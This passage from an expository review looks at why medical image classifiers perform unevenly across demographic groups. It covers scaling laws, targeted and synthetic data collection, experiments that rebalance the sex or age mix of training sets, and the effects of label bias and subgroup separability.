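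Suppose a blood marker rises with age at the same rate in two groups but starts from a higher level in one. Every patient helps the model estimate the rate, so the error in the rate depends on the total number of patients, $n$. The error in a group's starting level depends on $n_g$, the number of patients in that group, because only they help the model estimate it.

An example without the shared term shows the effect of the floor. A small group has an own term of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ and a floor of 0.10. The larger group has 50,000 examples, an own term of the same form and a floor of 0.06, so its loss is 0.064.

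| Examples from the small group | Own term | Floor | Loss | Gap to the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.080 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 0.114 | 0.050 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.040 |

Adding the first 4,500 new patients lowers the group's loss by 0.031, while adding the next 45,000 lowers it by only 0.010. Even when both groups have 50,000 patients, half of the original gap remains.

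Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions from patients above and below the age of 55. In the fit, almost all of the improvement for older patients came from their own images, with an exponent of 0.20. At that rate, halving the loss takes 32 times as many images. For younger patients, a larger total number of images also helped.

Estimates of these constants are unreliable, because quite different values can fit the same data about equally well. The floor is especially hard to estimate while the other terms are still large. The law is therefore more useful for checking whether a group's error is still falling than for predicting where it will level off.

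The researchers also tried using the law to plan data collection. They took a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the law, and calculated which mix of new reviews should work best for the worse-served genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall loss. But when the new dataset was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

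New data can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. Of the 16,965 skin images in the full training set, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. This risk is greater when developers add whole datasets from other hospitals.

### Collecting images of darker skin

Dermatology offers a test of targeted collection. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that AI systems tended to be more accurate on lighter skin. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built a dataset to measure this gap and then used it to retrain models.

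Their Diverse Dermatology Images dataset has 656 photographs of lesions from Stanford clinics, each with a biopsy result. It includes 208 images of light skin and 207 of dark skin (types I–II and V–VI on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale). The researchers matched the light-skin images to the dark-skin ones by diagnosis where they could, and by the patient's age and sex and the date of the photograph.

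Three existing models that distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data. On the new images, their AUCs were between 0.56 and 0.67, and all three did worse on dark skin. One of them, DeepDerm, detected 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Part of that difference came from the threshold, because DeepDerm also raised more false alarms on light skin. But its AUC was also lower on dark skin, at 0.50, which is no better than chance.

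The researchers first retrained DeepDerm on its original data with group DRO and two other methods meant to make models work equally well across groups. The gap remained, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.63 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin. These methods balanced the images by source and diagnosis, not by skin tone, so this was not a direct test of rebalancing. Few images of dark skin would have been available for balancing by skin tone, because most of the patients in the original data were white.

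Next they fine-tuned two of the models on 60% of the new images, about 390 photographs, of which roughly 124 showed dark skin. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the AUCs on the held-out test images.

| | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Model trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

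Results improved on both dark and light skin, but more on dark skin, which closed the gap. Remarkably few images were enough. But each test split had only about ten malignant lesions on dark skin, and the training and test images came from the same clinics.

The before-and-after comparison also does not isolate the effect of skin tone. The new photographs came mostly from smartphones, whereas the HAM10000 images are dermoscopic, meaning doctors took them through a magnifying instrument. The new dataset included rare diseases that the original data mostly lacked.

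Common cancers made up 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. Among common diseases alone, the gap disappeared for one model, ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but remained for the other two. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone in the same images and asks whether the mix of diseases explains more of the drop in performance on new data. If so, a developer who collected thousands of photographs of ordinary moles on dark skin would balance the skin tones but still lack the rare cancers. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* also concludes that demographic balance alone does not solve the problem.

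The biopsies probably mattered too. Three dermatologists who saw only the photographs correctly identified 93% of the common cancers on light skin but 62% (10 of 16) of those on dark skin. Many skin datasets take their labels from this kind of visual judgement, so new images labelled the same way could have added more wrong labels for dark skin than for light.

Even after fine-tuning, no AUC exceeded 0.77. Some of the remaining error may be noise that more photographs cannot remove, because doctors had found every benign lesion in the dataset suspicious enough to biopsy.

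### Generating the missing images

Collecting biopsy-confirmed images is slow, and some combinations of group and disease are rare everywhere. Developers can try to fill these gaps with synthetic images, usually from a diffusion model. During training, a program adds random static to real images and the model learns to remove it. The model can then turn pure static into a new image. If it also receives each image's labels during training, such as "female, fluid in the lungs", developers can later request any combination of labels. A dataset with five examples of a disease in elderly women can then gain 2,000 synthetic ones.

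Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested this approach on three kinds of image. They could generate equal numbers of synthetic images for each group while keeping each disease as common as in the original data. They trained the classifier on real and synthetic images together, then tested it on images from the same source as the training data and on images from elsewhere.

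- For chest X-rays, they trained on CheXpert and tested on the NIH data. The average AUC for five diseases rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the AUC gap between the sexes shrank by 45%. On CheXpert itself, the gap between racial groups shrank by 32%.
- For microscope images of lymph nodes, where the task was to detect the spread of breast cancer, accuracy at a new hospital was 48.5% higher in relative terms than with plain training. Most of this did not require synthetic images, because simply varying the colours of the real ones came within 3.2% of the best result.
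- For skin photographs, they limited one sex to at most 100 training images. With synthetic images, the model's sensitivity to skin cancers rose by 27% on the original population and by 64% on Australian patients, where the gap between the sexes also became 7.5 times smaller. Oversampling narrowed the gap only slightly.

The skin results are the most impressive, but part of the improvement may come from real images, because the generator had also learned from unlabelled photographs of the Australian population. The X-ray generator had no NIH images, so its smaller improvement is better evidence that synthetic images can help at a hospital the developers know nothing about.

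The skin generator had few labelled training images of some diseases, according to the preprint of the same study (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2023). The training set had fewer than 50 labelled images of melanoma, and experts were highly confident about only five. Dermatologists reviewed a sample of 488 synthetic images covering eight conditions and judged half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis matched the requested condition 56% of the time, about as often as dermatologists agreed on real images (54%). The researchers still warn in the published paper that synthetic images should only supplement the collection of real ones.

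Later work suggests that the order of training matters. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated 40,000 chest CT slices, 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age bands and COVID-19 status. The table shows results for ten age and sex groups, measured by a correlation score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

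| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.81 | 0.52 |

When synthetic slices outnumbered real ones 80 to 1 in a single mixture, the flaws of the synthetic slices dominated, but training on the real slices last could correct those flaws. The paper describes this as a hundredfold saving in real data, because a model trained this way with 585 real slices did better than the standard model trained on 58,499. But the generator had learned from 62,829 labelled slices from 644 other patients, so the whole method used more real data than the standard model.

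Balance seems to have contributed. Synthetic slices that copied the uneven mix of the real data led to worse average results than training on real data alone, regardless of how many real slices were used afterward. But the balance by age may have been only approximate. A separate classifier assigned synthetic slices to the requested age band only about a third of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

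*FairGen* (2026) combines resampling with guidance from physicians on which generated images look right. It reports fairness improvements of 96% for skin images, 80% for chest X-rays and 35% for brain MRI. These figures combine several measures of differences between groups, so they do not show how much the worst-served group improved.

### When the generator has seen few patients

A generator has to learn what a group looks like from the same scarce data as the classifier. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "imbalanced generator problem". In its MIMIC-CXR training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have 47 to 92 images each, from 26 to 48 patients. The systematic review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that generators of skin images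 can under-represent darker skin or produce images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

A program computes synthetic images from its training data and random numbers, so the images cannot contain facts about a group that the data lacked. Suppose 5% of a group's patients have an unusual form of a disease. If we choose 26 patients from the group at random, the chance that none has it is $0.95^{26}$, or about 26%. If none does, 10,000 synthetic images based on those patients will not show what it looks like in that group. Adding these images does not raise $n_g$ in the scaling law from 26 to 10,000.

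Synthetic images can still help by carrying over what the generator learned from other groups or from unlabelled images. They also give the classifier more varied examples, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorise a few patients.

CompDiff, the generator in the second study by Ibrahim's team, represents age, sex and race separately so that it can combine what it learned from elderly patients, Asian patients and women to generate an X-ray of an elderly Asian woman. To test this, the researchers removed 16 rare combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and then generated images of them. For all 16, CompDiff's images were statistically closer to real X-rays of the missing group than images from two other generators were. Two radiologists, who did not know where each image came from, rated CompDiff's images an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.1 and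 2.4 for the other generators and 4.9 for real X-rays.

The benefit for diagnosis was modest. Classifiers trained only on CompDiff's images had an average AUC of 0.796 on real MIMIC-CXR images, compared with 0.785 for those trained on images from one of the other generators. In another comparison, the underdiagnosis rate was 40% with CompDiff's images and 44% and 46% with the other generators' images. These comparisons show which generator is better, but they don't measure how much synthetic images add to real ones.

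CompDiff's synthetic images were also used to test a classifier. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the classifier's AUC was 0.88 on 51 real test images, but 0.78 on both a larger set of 211 and the synthetic images. Across the nine rarest groups, estimates from synthetic images were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.074 for the small real test set. For the nine most common groups, the real test set was more accurate. These results come from a single classifier.

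Combining attributes works only if a disease looks much the same in the combined group as in the groups that share its age, sex or race. If pneumonia looked different in elderly Asian women than in other elderly people, other Asian people and other women, the generator could not reproduce the difference. Its images might look realistic but train the classifier on the wrong signs, and only X-rays of real patients from that group would reveal the mistake.

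## When changing a group's share of the training set changes its results

Adding patients from one group raises both the group's share of the training set and the total number of images, so it can be hard to tell which change helped. Several research teams have therefore kept the training set the same size and replaced patients from one group with patients from another. If women's results improve as women replace men, the model learns more about women from a woman's X-ray than from a man's. If women's results stay the same, the two X-rays are equally useful for that task.

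### The share of women in chest X-ray data

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues varied the share of women in the NIH chest X-rays from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Every split had 48,568 images, almost as many as there are images of women in the whole collection. The male and female sets contained the same number of images of each of 14 diseases, so differences in prevalence could not affect the comparison. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured AUC separately for men and women.

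Women had a lower AUC when the model had trained only on men than when it had trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When women made up 25% of the training set, their average AUC across the 14 diseases was still significantly lower than when they made up 50%, and the same was true for men when they were the minority. Raising a group's share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference to its average AUC. The same tendency appeared in CheXpert, with 27,147 images per split, and with two other types of network.

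This is good evidence for balancing, because equal shares worked for both sexes without making either's results measurably worse. It also suggests that men's and women's X-rays are partly interchangeable, because women's results did not get measurably worse when images of men replaced half of the images of women.

### Gaps that remain at every share

Breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested whether this explains why models perform differently for women and men. Some patients in the NIH data have as many as 184 images, so the researchers used only one per patient to keep a few people from strongly influencing a model. Where possible they chose an image that showed the disease, because they distrusted the "no finding" labels. They then trained separate models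 for each disease on training sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits.

The share of women in the training set affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but in most comparisons it did not determine which sex had the better results. For pneumothorax in the NIH data, men had a higher AUC even when every training image showed a woman. In CheXpert, women had the higher AUC for the same disease.

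A difference in anatomy should have produced a gap in the same direction in both datasets. The researchers also cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

Finally, they took pneumothorax models trained on equal numbers of women and men and tested them on both datasets. A large gap appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the model had trained on. Something about the NIH patients, images or labels seems to cause this gap, and changing the share of women in the training set would not remove it.

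### When the other group's images work better

In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) studied models that outline organs in abdominal CT scans. For each of two public datasets, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, they trained one model only on men and another on the same number of women, then tested both models on both sexes.

The Dice score measures how much the model's outline overlaps with the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the relative change in each sex's score when the model trained on data from the other sex instead of the same sex.

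| | Women, TotalSegmentator | Men, TotalSegmentator | Women, AMOS | Men, AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | +3.6% | −5.9% | +0.3% | −0.1% |
| Left kidney | +2.5% | −6.2% | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| Liver | +1.6% | −0.7% | −2.6% | −0.2% |
| Pancreas | +4.2% | −2.8% | +1.4% | −1.6% |

The model did worse on men in all eight comparisons after training on women, and better on women in seven of eight after training on men. The large drops for men's kidneys and the improvement for women's left kidneys in AMOS were statistically significant, but not all of the other differences were. Age had a similar effect. In both datasets, the model outlined the left kidneys of people under 50 significantly better after training only on people over 70.

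The paper suggests that the variety of anatomy in the training images matters more than the patients' sex. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 mL for men and 69 mL for women, so training on men exposed a model to a wider range of kidney sizes. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a correlation across a few training sets, and other differences between the groups could not be ruled out. The paper also compared only single-sex training sets, so a mixed set might have worked better for everyone.

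### The sex ratio in skin-lesion data

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024) got a different result for skin lesions in *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*. They trained models on 3,528 lesions, setting the share of women at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They kept equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and, within each sex, equal numbers of patients above and below 60.

When the training set was all men or 75% men, the models had a higher AUC for men. With 50% or 75% women, the models mostly showed no significant difference between the sexes. With only women, they did better for women. Each sex had its best results when the models were trained on that sex alone, but women's best results were still worse than men's.

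In the chest X-rays, by contrast, a balanced set had worked as well for each sex as a single-sex set. The skin training sets were less than a tenth of the size, so half of the images may have been too few to learn from. The skin results are also less certain, because there were only five repetitions and the threshold for significance was a p-value of 0.1 rather than the usual 0.05.

They also tried two other ways of training. A model trained to predict the patient's sex along with the diagnosis had about the same gaps. With a penalty for encoding the patient's sex, the gap disappeared only when the training data came only from women.

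### A nearly straight line in anomaly detection

The link between a group's share of the training set and its results is much more regular in anomaly detection. An anomaly detector learns only from images of healthy people, then scores each new image by how much it differs from those images. A high score suggests disease. If few of the training images show women, the detector may give healthy women high scores and raise false alarms.

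Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained 1,560 anomaly detection models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH data. They varied the training shares of sex and age groups in all three datasets, and of racial groups in MIMIC-CXR. They measured performance for each group with a variant of the AUC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient from the whole test set scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person from that group.

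This measure rose almost in a straight line with the group's share. The correlation was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race, where 1 is a perfect line. For White patients alone, it was only 0.40. A developer could train one model without any data from a group and another on that group alone, then draw a line between their results to estimate the result for any mix, with an average error of about 0.006.

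Some groups' results depended more on their share of the training set than others' did. Raising a group's share from 0% to 100% increased the measure by 0.089 for women and 0.074 for patients under about 30, but by only 0.050 for men and 0.040 for patients over 60.

The ordinary AUC, which compares a group's sick patients with healthy people from the same group, did not show this pattern. In the NIH data, adding more men or older patients left this AUC similar or lower for every group. Changing a group's share therefore mainly shifted its scores relative to everyone else's. The X-ray and skin-lesion studies above could have missed this shift because they report only the AUC within each group.

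### When equal shares are not the fairest mix

Training on equal shares of men and women did not make the anomaly detectors perform equally well for both sexes. With half women in the NIH training data, the detectors scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. The gap was smallest when women made up 70% of the training data for CheXpert, 80% for MIMIC-CXR and 100% for NIH.

At the slopes above, changing the training set from half women to all women would raise women's result by about 0.045 and lower men's by 0.025. That would remove about 0.07 of the 0.11 gap in the NIH data, but roughly a third of the narrowing would come from worse results for men.

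Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, examined why the fairest mix of groups in a training set can be uneven. They created artificial data for two groups, "men" and "women", and made the task harder for women by flipping some of their training labels. The fairest mix was half and half with no flipped labels, and included more women as they flipped more. With 40% flipped, training on a set of 80% women gave a gap between the groups 10.6 points smaller than training on a balanced set. In these data, the mix with the smallest gap also gave the highest overall accuracy. More examples help here because a model can average out random labeling errors if it has enough correct labels.

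They then tested real images. Detecting signs of lung disease in CheXpert was slightly harder in images of women, and a training set with 60% women produced a smaller gap than a balanced one. The gap with the balanced set was already small, so this is weak evidence. Identifying blond hair in CelebA was harder in images of men. A training set with 80% men reduced the gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by about 0.45 points. If the test set had equal numbers of men and women, accuracy rose by about 2 points for men and fell by about 1 for women.

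The study calls a task harder for a group if the group has worse results after balanced training. If the group's results also improve as its share of the training set grows, then almost by definition the fairest mix includes more of that group. A developer still has to check whether the group's results improve this way and how much the other group's results worsen.

In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) studied data collection from several sites. They found that training sets that matched the population's demographics more closely often led to less fair classifiers. Over-sampling under-represented groups could also increase the bias against them.

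### Eleven mixes for each attribute

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to explain why a group's share of the training data matters in some experiments but hardly matters in others. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it on eleven sets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

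They repeated this for many attributes of the same data. For chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, where the task was to detect pleural effusion, the attributes included the patient's sex, race and insurance, as well as the view (frontal or side) and the type of scanner. The other real datasets were HAM10000 (skin lesions) and CivilComments (online comments). They ran each mix nine times.

To measure how much a group's accuracy depended on its share of the training set, they fitted a straight line to its results across the eleven mixes. Accuracy here is the average of the percentage of sick patients whom the model flags and the percentage of healthy patients whom it clears. A slope of 0.14 means that the group's accuracy is 14 percentage points higher when its share is 100% than when it is 0%. They also tried the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, but its estimates were unstable.

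The slopes for individual groups ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows the average for each pair of groups, in percentage points. Fine-tuning could change the whole network in one version and only the final layer in the other.

| Data | Groups | Whole network | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Under or over 60 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
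| | Women or men | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | White or non-White | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| | Random halves | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Location on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Women or men | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation or none | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mention of race or none | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Random halves | 0.8 | −0.1 |

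The random halves show roughly how much of a slope can be chance. In the X-rays, the slopes for sex and race are close to zero, while the slopes for view and scanner are clearly larger. In the skin lesions, sex mattered much more, which fits the results of Raumanns and colleagues. But the skin models also learned from far fewer images. Their first round of training used 2,000, compared with 33,237 for the X-ray models. When the researchers used fewer X-rays for fine-tuning, the slopes became slightly steeper.

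The small slope for sex in the X-rays is compatible with the results of Larrazabal and colleagues. The models they trained only on men had no X-rays of women to learn from, whereas these models had learned from both sexes before fine-tuning. Larrazabal and colleagues also tested 14 diseases instead of one.

### Three explanations that do not hold consistently

Alloula and colleagues tested three common ideas about which groups benefit most from a larger share:

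- groups that were rare in the first round of training
- groups for which the model performed poorly before fine-tuning
- groups with a very uneven mix of positive and negative examples, such as sick and healthy patients

None of the ideas about when a group's share affects its results held in all three real datasets. For example, X-rays showing support devices, such as tubes, made up only about a fifth of the MIMIC-CXR images, yet raising their share had almost no effect on accuracy when training changed only the final layer.

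The ideas did hold in some of the data. A group's accuracy before fine-tuning was significantly correlated with its slope in the X-rays (0.52) and the comments (0.93). In the comments, the mix of positive and negative examples was also strongly correlated with the slope (−0.95). In the skin lesions, none of the three factors was significantly correlated with the slope.

### How differently the model represents the groups

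The paper proposes a different explanation, called the latent separation hypothesis. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation (1,024 numbers in the X-ray model). Its final layer then calculates the disease score from this list.

If the lists for sick women follow the same distribution as those for sick men, and likewise for healthy women and healthy men, a final layer that works for men will also work for women, so it makes little difference which sex supplies the training images. But if frontal and side views have very different lists, a final layer trained only on frontal views may put the line between sick and healthy in the wrong place for side views.

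To measure how far apart two groups are, the researchers used the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_S \left|\mu(S)-\nu(S)\right| .$$

Suppose one number in the list can be low, medium or high. Among sick women, the proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%, and among sick men they are 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is the largest difference between the sexes for any outcome or combination of outcomes, which here is 10 percentage points, or 0.1. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. The researchers compared sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy, so that a difference in prevalence would not count as separation.

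Their theorem concerns two models that produce the same representations but have different final layers, for example because one final layer learned mostly from men and the other mostly from women. Let $A'$ and $A''$ be the models' overall accuracies, and $A'_g$ and $A''_g$ their accuracies in group $g$. If the distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$, both among the sick and among the healthy, then

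$$\left|A'_g-A''_g\right| \le 2\varepsilon + \left|A'-A''\right| .$$

The proof uses the fact that a final layer divides all possible lists into those it classifies as sick and those it classifies as healthy. If sick women's lists have almost the same distribution as those of all sick patients, the proportion of sick women the model flags differs from the proportion of all sick patients it flags by at most $\varepsilon$. The same reasoning applies to healthy women. Each model's accuracy for women is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies for women differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the difference between their overall accuracies.

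For example, if the distance is 0.05 and the models' overall accuracies are 80% and 81%, their accuracies for women can differ by at most 11 percentage points.

### A test with coloured digits

The researchers illustrated the idea with handwritten digits, half red and half green. The model had to tell even digits from odd ones, which depends on a digit's shape and not its colour.

As expected, the model represented red and green digits almost alike. The distance between low digits (below 5) and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours. Changing the share of red digits in the fine-tuning data had almost no effect on accuracy for either colour. But accuracy on low digits fell sharply when the data contained few of them, and the same was true of high digits.

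None of the three common explanations can account for this. Each of the four groups made up half of the original data, had equal numbers of even and odd digits, and had the same accuracy before fine-tuning.

In the three real datasets, the results of groups that the model represented more differently also depended more on their share of the training set. This correlation held whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, but its strength ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The differences in representation were generally larger between groups defined by an attribute of the image, such as the view in an X-ray or the source of a skin photograph, than between demographic groups.

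### Two radiology foundation models

A developer could use this result to decide which groups to balance before fine-tuning a foundation model. The researchers tested this with two models, each trained on more than a million images. CheXagent was trained on X-rays and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 was trained on images alone.

They first used MIMIC-CXR images to measure how differently the models represented groups. In both models, the distances between groups' representations were largest for imaging attributes, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Under the hypothesis, balancing by view or procedure (portable or fixed scanner) should therefore help more than balancing by sex or race.

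They then trained a new final layer for each model on 16,000 images, varying the mix of groups. Balancing by view or procedure raised the average accuracy across groups by 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race made almost no difference. They got similar results when they also adjusted some of CheXagent's internal parameters. Across all attributes, the correlation between distance and slope ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

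### Limits of the theorem and the evidence

The theorem implies that if a model represents two groups almost alike, changing their shares of the training set cannot affect one group's accuracy much more than it affects overall accuracy. If the model represents them very differently, their shares may or may not matter. The theorem does not predict which mix is best or explain why training on men's scans might improve results for women's organs. A more varied training set could improve results for everyone, and the theorem allows for this because it accounts for the change in overall accuracy.

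The limit it sets is also loose. For most groups in the digits, X-rays and comments, the limit was between 0 and 25 percentage points, while the average slopes for final-layer training in the two real datasets were below 2 points. For the skin lesions, the limit was above 50 points even for random halves, because the small test set inflated the measured distances.

Even these limits are only approximate. The theorem uses the distance between whole lists of numbers, but the researchers calculated a distance for each number separately and averaged those distances. The distance between the whole lists can be much larger than this average. For example, two numbers might each have the same distribution in women and men, even though the patient's sex can be determined from the two together. The average is useful for finding where balancing may help, but a small value does not guarantee that a group's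 share is unimportant.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mostly correlational and covers few attributes (ten in the X-rays, five in the skin lesions and six in the comments). To test for a causal link, the researchers added a penalty that pushed an X-ray model to represent frontal and side views more similarly. This reduced the average distance between groups by about 13%, and the average effect of group share on accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But the model's overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The result supports the hypothesis, but a less accurate model may depend less on group share for reasons unrelated to the distance between groups.

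All of these experiments replaced one group's examples with another's, so they do not show what happens when a hospital adds patients without removing any. The groups were also broad, so the result for non-White patients could hide a strong effect in one ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could use their results as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

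## Causes of disparity that balanced data leaves in place

A training set can hold equal numbers of women and men and still be less informative about the women, because balancing the numbers doesn't correct other problems in the data. The women's labels may be wrong more often, the disease may be harder to see in their X-rays, or clinics may have taken their X-rays with different equipment.

### Wrong labels in one group

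Suppose doctors missed a disease in 30% of the women who had it, and the X-rays of the women they missed were labeled "healthy". Of 1,000 sick women in the training set, 300 have the wrong label. If the hospital adds another 1,000 sick women whose X-rays were labeled the same way, 600 of the 2,000 will have the wrong label, which is still 30%. Oversampling also leaves the proportion at 30%, and it repeats the same 300 mistakes.

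Training moves a model's score for an image towards the share of similar images that have a disease label. Suppose doctors label every case of disease in men but miss 30% of cases in women, however the X-ray looks. Among X-rays whose appearance means a 60% chance of disease, 60% of the men's have a disease label, but only 42% of the women's do (0.7 × 60%). With a threshold of 50%, the model flags these men and clears these women. It flags a woman only when her real chance of disease is above about 71% (50% / 0.7).

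More data makes this error more likely, because the additional examples reduce variance but bring the model closer to the wrong answer. Among 100 such X-rays of women, there is about a 1 in 15 chance that at least half happen to have a disease label, in which case the model might flag similar women. Among 200, the chance is about 1 in 70.

### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

The example assumes that the model can distinguish women's X-rays from men's. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, show why this matters. For an image $x$ and groups $a$, the chance of a disease label is

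$$p(\text{disease label}\mid x) = \sum_a p(\text{disease label}\mid x, a)\; p(a\mid x) .$$

If the image reveals the patient's group, $p(a\mid x)$ is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the others, so the model can learn a separate rule for each group. The model has to apply one average rule to everyone if the image contains no information about the group, because $p(a\mid x)$ is then the group's share of the data.

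The table continues the example, assuming that the disease is equally common in both sexes. It shows how high a patient's real chance of disease must be before the model flags them. With correct labels, this threshold would be 50% for everyone.

| Women's share of the training set | Women, if the model can tell the sexes apart | Men, if the model can tell the sexes apart | Everyone, if it cannot |
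|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 59% |

Balancing the data by sex does not help women if the model can tell the sexes apart. If it cannot, balancing raises the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, so the model misses more disease in both sexes. A comparison between women and men might not reveal this increase, because the model treats them alike.

Jones and his co-authors first measured how well a network could identify patients' groups from different kinds of medical image. They call this subgroup separability, and the table gives it as an AUC.

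| Images | Sex | Under or over 60 | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (photographs of the retina) | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For each of these eleven combinations, they took a random 25% of the sick patients in one group (women, older patients, non-White patients or those with darker skin) and relabelled them as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original labels, then tested all of them against the original labels.

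Accuracy did not fall significantly for either group where separability was below 0.9. The wrong labels were a small part of the whole dataset, and the models could mostly learn the right rule from the other group. As separability rose, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, while the other group was largely unaffected. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where men's accuracy also fell significantly. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model learned separate rules for the two sexes, which left it with fewer examples for each.

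In this comparison, every combination above 0.9 comes from chest X-rays and every combination below it from skin or eye images, so something else about X-rays could explain part of the difference.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one dataset throughout. Their models classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. The researchers divided the data in two ways: by the scanner's manufacturer, which gave three groups that a network could identify perfectly (AUC 1.00), and into random thirds, which it could identify no better than chance (AUC 0.50). In one group at a time, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the second-highest of four density categories.

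The threshold was set so that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the non-dense images in the validation set. The table shows the affected group's true-positive rate, measured against the correct labels.

| Group with wrong labels | Share of images | All labels correct | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
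| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

Wrong labels in the Fujifilm or GE images mostly harmed results for that group, while mislabeling a random third of the images harmed results for the other two thirds just as much. This happened even though each training batch had equal numbers of dense and non-dense images.

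The large drop for Hologic came from the threshold. Mislabelled dense images still get fairly high scores, so they count as false positives in the validation set. To keep the apparent false-positive rate at 10%, the threshold has to rise, and the model then misses many more dense images. With correct validation labels, the same training data gave a true-positive rate of almost 90%. In a case like this, a hospital could recover most of the loss by relabelling only the images it uses to set the threshold. For Fujifilm and GE, it would also have to correct the training labels.

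### Finding and correcting the wrong labels

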